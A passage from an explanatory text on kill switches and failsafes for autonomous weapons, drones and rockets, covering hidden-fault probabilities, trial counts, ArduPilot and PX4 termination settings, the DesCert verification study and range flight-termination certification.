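The two sides disagree mainly about the exception for new targets. Militaries want it because they expect heavy jamming and fast attacks. Human Rights Watch would reject it because a commander's advance approval doesn't let anyone intervene. The vehicle example partly supports each position. In an area with almost no civilians, a short and narrow approval may be defensible if the weapon can confirm where it is. Near a town, the weapon would be wrong half the time, and no plausible military gain would justify that.

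The exception could also spread. If a weapon carries locked software for selecting targets, a change of settings can unlock it, and an army that is losing because of jamming will be tempted to make that change on all its weapons. A weapon without the software can't be made autonomous this way. The 2023 directive requires a new review when a modification makes an existing weapon autonomous, but a deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, when the temptation to unlock the software will be greatest.

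### What happens to the warhead

Even after losing permission to attack, a loitering munition still carries explosive and will eventually run out of power. It can fly back to a recovery area if it knows its position and has enough charge. Otherwise it has to come down, leaving explosive on the ground, which is the problem the mine protocol addresses. But the munition isn't covered, because a mine under the protocol is a munition placed on, under or near the ground to explode when a person or vehicle comes close.

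The protocol's figures still give an idea of the scale. Suppose an army launches 1,000 such munitions and half of them lose contact without finding a permitted target. If a tenth of those 500 fail to self-destruct, 50 armed munitions are left on the ground. With a back-up that meets the protocol's standard of one in 1,000, an average of 0.5 of the 500 could still go off as designed, although the rest of the 50 would still contain explosive.

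Self-destruction is safest high above empty ground. Over a town, a munition that disarms itself and falls may do less harm than one that explodes, even though a disposal team will later have to collect it. The munition therefore needs to disarm early, while it still has enough battery power to steer to where it will come down. The designer has to reserve power for running the motor, steering to an empty field and firing the self-destruct charge, which leaves the weapon less time to search.

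## How can anyone know that it will work?

An on-board kill switch does nothing on most missions, so a broken one can look the same as a working one. A pilot notices within seconds if a drone's motor controller fails. But if the contacts weld together in the relay that should cut power to the motors, the drone still flies normally, and only a test or an emergency will reveal the fault.

### How long a fault can stay hidden

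Suppose that hidden faults that disable the switch arise at a constant rate of λ per hour. The owner tests the switch every T hours and immediately repairs any fault. The chance that the switch has broken t hours after a test is 1 − exp(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This chance rises almost in a straight line from zero to λT, so its average is half the final value:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2.

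A demand is an occasion on which the switch should act. With λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one fault in about 11 years, the interval between tests makes a large difference:

| Interval between tests | Average probability of failure on demand | If each test also has a 1% chance of leaving the switch disabled |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| One month | 0.37% | 1.4% |
| One week | 0.08% | 1.1% |
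| One day | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The last column allows for the mistakes people make during tests, such as leaving a connector unplugged. Even if the next test always corrects the mistake, frequent testing can't bring the failure probability below 1 per cent. The owner would gain more from a quick check after each test than from testing more often.

The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault. Suppose the monthly test misses one kind of fault, which accounts for a tenth of the total, and nothing else reveals it during the switch's ten-year life. The average failure probability is then

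0.9 × 0.37% + 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ × 87,600/2 ≈ 4.7%.

That is slightly worse than a yearly test that misses nothing. An owner who presses a test button every month and sees a green light may be testing only the light and its wiring.

### Why trials alone can't prove it

A team could measure the failure probability by triggering the switch many times. If that probability were 1 in 1,000, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent at n = 2,995, so a team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, the team needs about 4,700 trials in total.

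The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of real emergencies. A computer can simulate 3,000 lost links overnight, but if every run repeats the same flight in calm air, the results are a poor guide to how the machine will behave on a gusty day over a town. A software update can also make the earlier trials poor evidence about the new version.

American test ranges require roughly this level of reliability for the systems that destroy stray rockets. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. The standard treats this requirement as met if the system complies with its rules for design, component testing and checks before flight, so 3,000 trials on real rockets aren't needed. The 0.999 is therefore a prediction supported by engineering rules rather than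 a measured success rate.

### Simulating the faults

Simulation lets a team test many emergencies without losing a robot. ArduPilot strongly recommends it before anyone uses the advanced failsafe functions on a real aircraft. Its simulator can reproduce a loss of the pilot's radio, as well as the losses of satellite reception and heartbeats mentioned earlier. The owner tests the fence by flying the simulated aircraft across it and tests the altitude limit by lowering the limit.

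Each of these tests covers only part of a real fault. Lowering the altitude limit checks whether the autopilot reacts when its height reading is above the limit, but not whether a real barometer would give the right reading. Switching off the satellite signal produces a clear loss of position, but a real receiver between buildings may keep reporting a position that is 50 metres wrong. The simulator also can't find a loose plug or a corroded relay on the owner's aircraft.

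PX4's browser simulation, described earlier, is a good way to find mistakes in the decision tree, but it covers less of the process. It starts with the faults already identified and ends before any motor responds. To test detection, a team has to produce the physical signs of a fault, for example by unplugging a receiver on the bench.

### What a proof covers

A simulation shows what happens in the cases somebody ran. Formal verification uses mathematical tools to check whether a property holds in every case that a model allows. Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *DesCert*, applied it to a new failsafe program for a multirotor drone running ArduPilot. The program was designed to check the drone's condition ten times a second and could run on a separate computer. Its original rules had this order of priority:

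| Priority | Event | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low battery | Return home, or land immediately below a second limit |
| 2 | No satellite fix for 3 seconds | Hover for 5 seconds, then fly to the last completed waypoint without satellites and land |
| 3 | Breach of the height limit, the maximum distance or the polygon fence | Try for 5 seconds to get back inside by a set margin, then land if this fails |
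| 4 | No heartbeat for 3 seconds | Fly to a prepared waiting point, then return home if contact isn't restored |

A drone that gets back inside the fence in time continues its mission. One that fails lands and reports its location.

The researchers rewrote these rules in CLEAR, a language that reads like English but has a grammar strict enough for a computer to analyse. The rewriting exposed several gaps before any proof began. The original description didn't fully explain what should happen when several faults occurred together. For example, a drone with a low battery was supposed to fly home, but that required satellite positioning, which might also have failed. The researchers added a rule that a drone with both faults should land at once. The three fence breaches also had equal priority, so two programmers could have implemented the same text differently. The final version put the height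 limit first, then the polygon and then the maximum distance.

An automatic analysis then found no contradictions in the rules but reported that they were incomplete. For example, the battery rules gave no command for a drone with 51 per cent charge and a good satellite fix. Shankar and colleagues explain that this was normal flight, which a different set of rules covered, so the warning didn't indicate a fault in the drone. But a reviewer who receives many such warnings may overlook one that points to a real gap.

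The team also used a model checker, a program that searches for any sequence of events that would break a stated property. One property was that the drone must not remain in its normal state when the battery falls below a limit. The checker confirmed this, but the property would also hold if the drone responded to an almost empty battery by hovering. Another property covered only drones that had lost contact more than three times. The rules required a reaction from the third loss onwards, so a mistake at the third loss would not have violated the property.

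Shankar and colleagues list no model-checked property for the geofence. Even a proof that the drone follows the geofence rules wouldn't show that five seconds is a suitable limit on time outside the fence before landing. A wind pushing the drone outwards at 5 metres per second would carry it 25 metres beyond the fence before it began to land, and it might keep drifting on the way down.

A proof also depends on correct definitions. The *DesCert* report prints a formula for distance that subtracts the squares of the coordinates, when it should square their differences. For two points at (300, 400) and (500, 0) metres, the printed formula gives a distance of zero, although they are about 447 metres apart. This may be only a misprint, but if the software contained the same error, a drone could register that it had reached a waiting point when it was still almost half a kilometre away. A proof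 that used the wrong definition might not reveal the error.

The work left out the program that carries sensor data to the failsafe and its commands to the autopilot. MAVLink doesn't guarantee delivery, so that program might have to repeat a landing command until the autopilot acknowledges it. The team also hadn't certified the translation from CLEAR to the model checker's language, and had analysed source code only in isolated examples. Automatically generated tests for the battery rules reached 64.6 per cent coverage.

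The study's strongest result is therefore the set of gaps the researchers found while writing the rules precisely. A small team without a model checker could get much of that benefit by writing down, for each reaction, which equipment it needs and what happens if that equipment has failed too.

### Testing the hardware

Even a correct program can't cut a motor's power through a broken wire, so engineers also test the hardware. They can't repeat these physical tests as often as simulations, so they often make the few they run much harsher than the expected flight.

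The Range Commanders Council gives the example of an electronic component that will fly ten times in temperatures from −10 to 30 °C. The manufacturer puts the component through eight cycles between −24 and 61 °C to look for defects. To test the design, it puts a sample through 24 cycles between −34 and 71 °C, then another 20 between −20 and 40 °C to allow for repeated use. A component that survives these tests probably has a good margin, but the tests don't produce a failure rate.

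The margin may disappear if the engineers have misjudged the flight conditions. The standard therefore requires a larger allowance, including an extra 11 °C for temperature, until data is available from three representative flights. The operator must measure vibration on at least three flights and adjust the limits if necessary.

Tests on a sample are good evidence only if the parts that fly match the sample. If a manufacturer moves production to another site or stops it for more than three years, the component has to pass the design tests again. For batteries, the limit on a break in production is normally one year.

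Under the standard, developers must list the ways damaged hardware could affect the software. The list must include a single flipped bit in memory, a flood of random data, a processor that jumps to the wrong instruction, and an input stuck on an old reading. Fail-safe circuits must allow testers to inject faults and watch the response. These tests can reveal faults that a simulation on an ordinary computer would miss, but they cover only the kinds of damage on the list.

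Testers also have to measure how quickly the system acts, because a switch that always works can still be too slow. Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the termination. In the earlier rocket example, the predicted impact point would move almost a kilometre in that time.

### Certifying a rocket's termination system

Certification adds an outside reviewer. Under the Range Commanders Council's standard, safety officials from the ranges go through the requirements line by line with the rocket's operator and mark each as applicable or not. They can also approve an alternative that achieves an equivalent result. They normally attend the tests, and someone independent must check the software before they approve the system. Any later change to the software needs the same kind of check.

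This process protects against wishful thinking much better than an owner testing a drone alone does. It can still fail if everyone involved wrongly agrees that a requirement doesn't apply, or if the rocket has a hazard that the standard doesn't cover.

Operators launching from the main US ranges on the east and west coasts had to switch to autonomous flight safety systems by 1 October 2025. Space Launch Delta 30, the Space Force unit at Vandenberg in California, lists the documents that support this change on its web portal, *Flight Termination System*. They include a roadmap of the policies and standards for certifying an autonomous system.

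The portal also has a timeline and test cases for validating the mission data load, the file that contains the rules for one mission. Validation is necessary because a certified unit with the wrong file could destroy a healthy rocket or let a dangerous one continue. Another document compares the capabilities and known deficiencies of each release of the shared flight software. These differ, so an operator has to check that the approved release can do what its mission requires.

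Space Launch Delta 30 warns that the portal is not a checklist and may contain errors. An operator that follows the portal's guidance is still responsible for meeting the standards agreed for its own rocket.

### Protection that nobody switched on

A kill switch can pass every factory test and still do nothing because of a wrong setting. The formula λT/2 doesn't cover this well, because a configuration error can exist from the first minute and last until somebody looks for it. If 2 per cent of drones fly with termination disabled by mistake, the failure probability across the fleet is at least 2 per cent, however good the hardware is.

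PX4 disables flight termination by default. If an owner selects "terminate" as the response to crossing the geofence, the drone won't shut down unless the owner also changes a separate setting called a circuit breaker. Because termination is dangerous, this extra step protects people who choose the option without understanding it. It also means the owner's screen can show "terminate" even though the drone won't shut down.

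With ArduPilot, as described earlier, the aircraft only sends a message unless the owner has entered a special value. Several other things have to be right before an aeroplane will terminate its flight at the fence:

- The autopilot's software includes the advanced failsafe functions, which some boards with little memory leave out.
- The owner has turned those functions on.
- The termination setting is 42 or 43.
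- The correct fence is in the autopilot's memory.
- The fence is active before take-off.

If each of the five conditions is right on 99 per cent of flights and the mistakes are independent, all five are right on about 95 per cent of flights. The aircraft would then lack this protection on about one flight in 20.

PX4's distance-aware return has the same weakness, since it can stay off without warning if the battery capacity is blank. Even with the capacity entered, the return stays inactive if a battery that sends its own data omits the remaining time, or if the drone has no valid home position. Two of the return modes also disable it while a valid mission is loaded, because PX4 doesn't estimate how long that route would take.

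Some settings cause false trips instead. If the margin inside a PX4 fence is wider than the space available, the drone counts as outside the inner boundary wherever it is. PX4 doesn't check for this when the owner enters the margin, but it won't arm a drone outside that boundary. An owner will probably notice that the drone won't arm and correct the margin, whereas a missing battery capacity can go unnoticed for years. Designers should therefore prefer setting errors that keep a drone on the ground to ones that silently disable a protection.

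The autopilot could also show the owner what it will do, instead of listing the settings. A screen that reads "Outside the fence: no reaction, because termination is disabled" would reveal the mistake immediately. The owner should read the settings back from the robot after the last change, since the copy on a laptop may be different. Even *DesCert* assumes that the fences, routes and battery limits are correct, so its proofs don't protect against these mistakes.

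### Testing an action that destroys the robot

Engineers test a kill switch in sections, from the sensor through the decision and the electrical output to the device that cuts the power or breaks the tank. They do this because they can't routinely test a destructive charge by firing it on the robot that will fly.

The autopilot's part of the chain is the easiest to test. ArduPilot can raise the voltage on a chosen output pin even when it is set only to announce a termination. On the bench, an owner can connect a lamp to that pin, stop the heartbeats and satellite signals, and see whether the lamp lights. Unlike checking for the message alone, this also tests the electrical output.

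The same feature can make a test dangerous. If the pin is still connected to a separate termination board, the board may cut the motors even though the owner chose a test value. The owner therefore has to disconnect the board or replace it with the lamp before the test, then reconnect the board before the real flight.

Rocket engineers have the same problem with reconnection. The Range Commanders Council wants the complete chain tested with the system in its final flight arrangement. While the rocket stands on the pad, a small transmitter fitted over the satellite antenna can send the unit signals from a simulated flight in which the rocket leaves its corridor. If testers have to disconnect part of the tracking equipment to do this, they must test the connection again afterwards.

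Testers replace the explosive initiator with a simulator that records whether the firing signal arrives. For a high-voltage firing unit, they can charge the capacitor and measure the energy it would deliver. The explosives need destructive tests, so engineers fire samples and infer how the rest of the batch will behave. The sections covered by each test should overlap, because otherwise both tests could miss a fault in a connector between two sections.

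The choice of device affects how much testing is possible. A fuel shutoff valve can open and close many times, so the standard requires that testers be able to operate it in the final check. An explosive cutter works only once, so it can't be fired as a test before use. A drone builder who chooses a relay can test it before every flight by cutting the motors, with the drone held down and people clear of the propellers, but must also show that the relay's contacts won't weld together.

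In shadow mode, the system makes its decisions during real flights but cannot act on them. SpaceX flew its system this way thirteen times before relying on it. Thirteen flights without a wrong decision would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the error rate was below about 21 per cent per flight. They would also reveal more about false trips than about failures to trip, because the system should not trip when the rocket is healthy.

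A team has to crash a real drone to learn whether the parachute will tangle in the propellers, or how far the drone will travel while the propellers slow down, because a bench test can't show either. Three successful terminations would show only that the failure probability is below about 63 per cent, so they are mainly useful for exposing problems that nobody had thought to test for. A team that can spare only one drone should therefore crash it with its normal load and flight settings, over empty ground and on a day with some wind.
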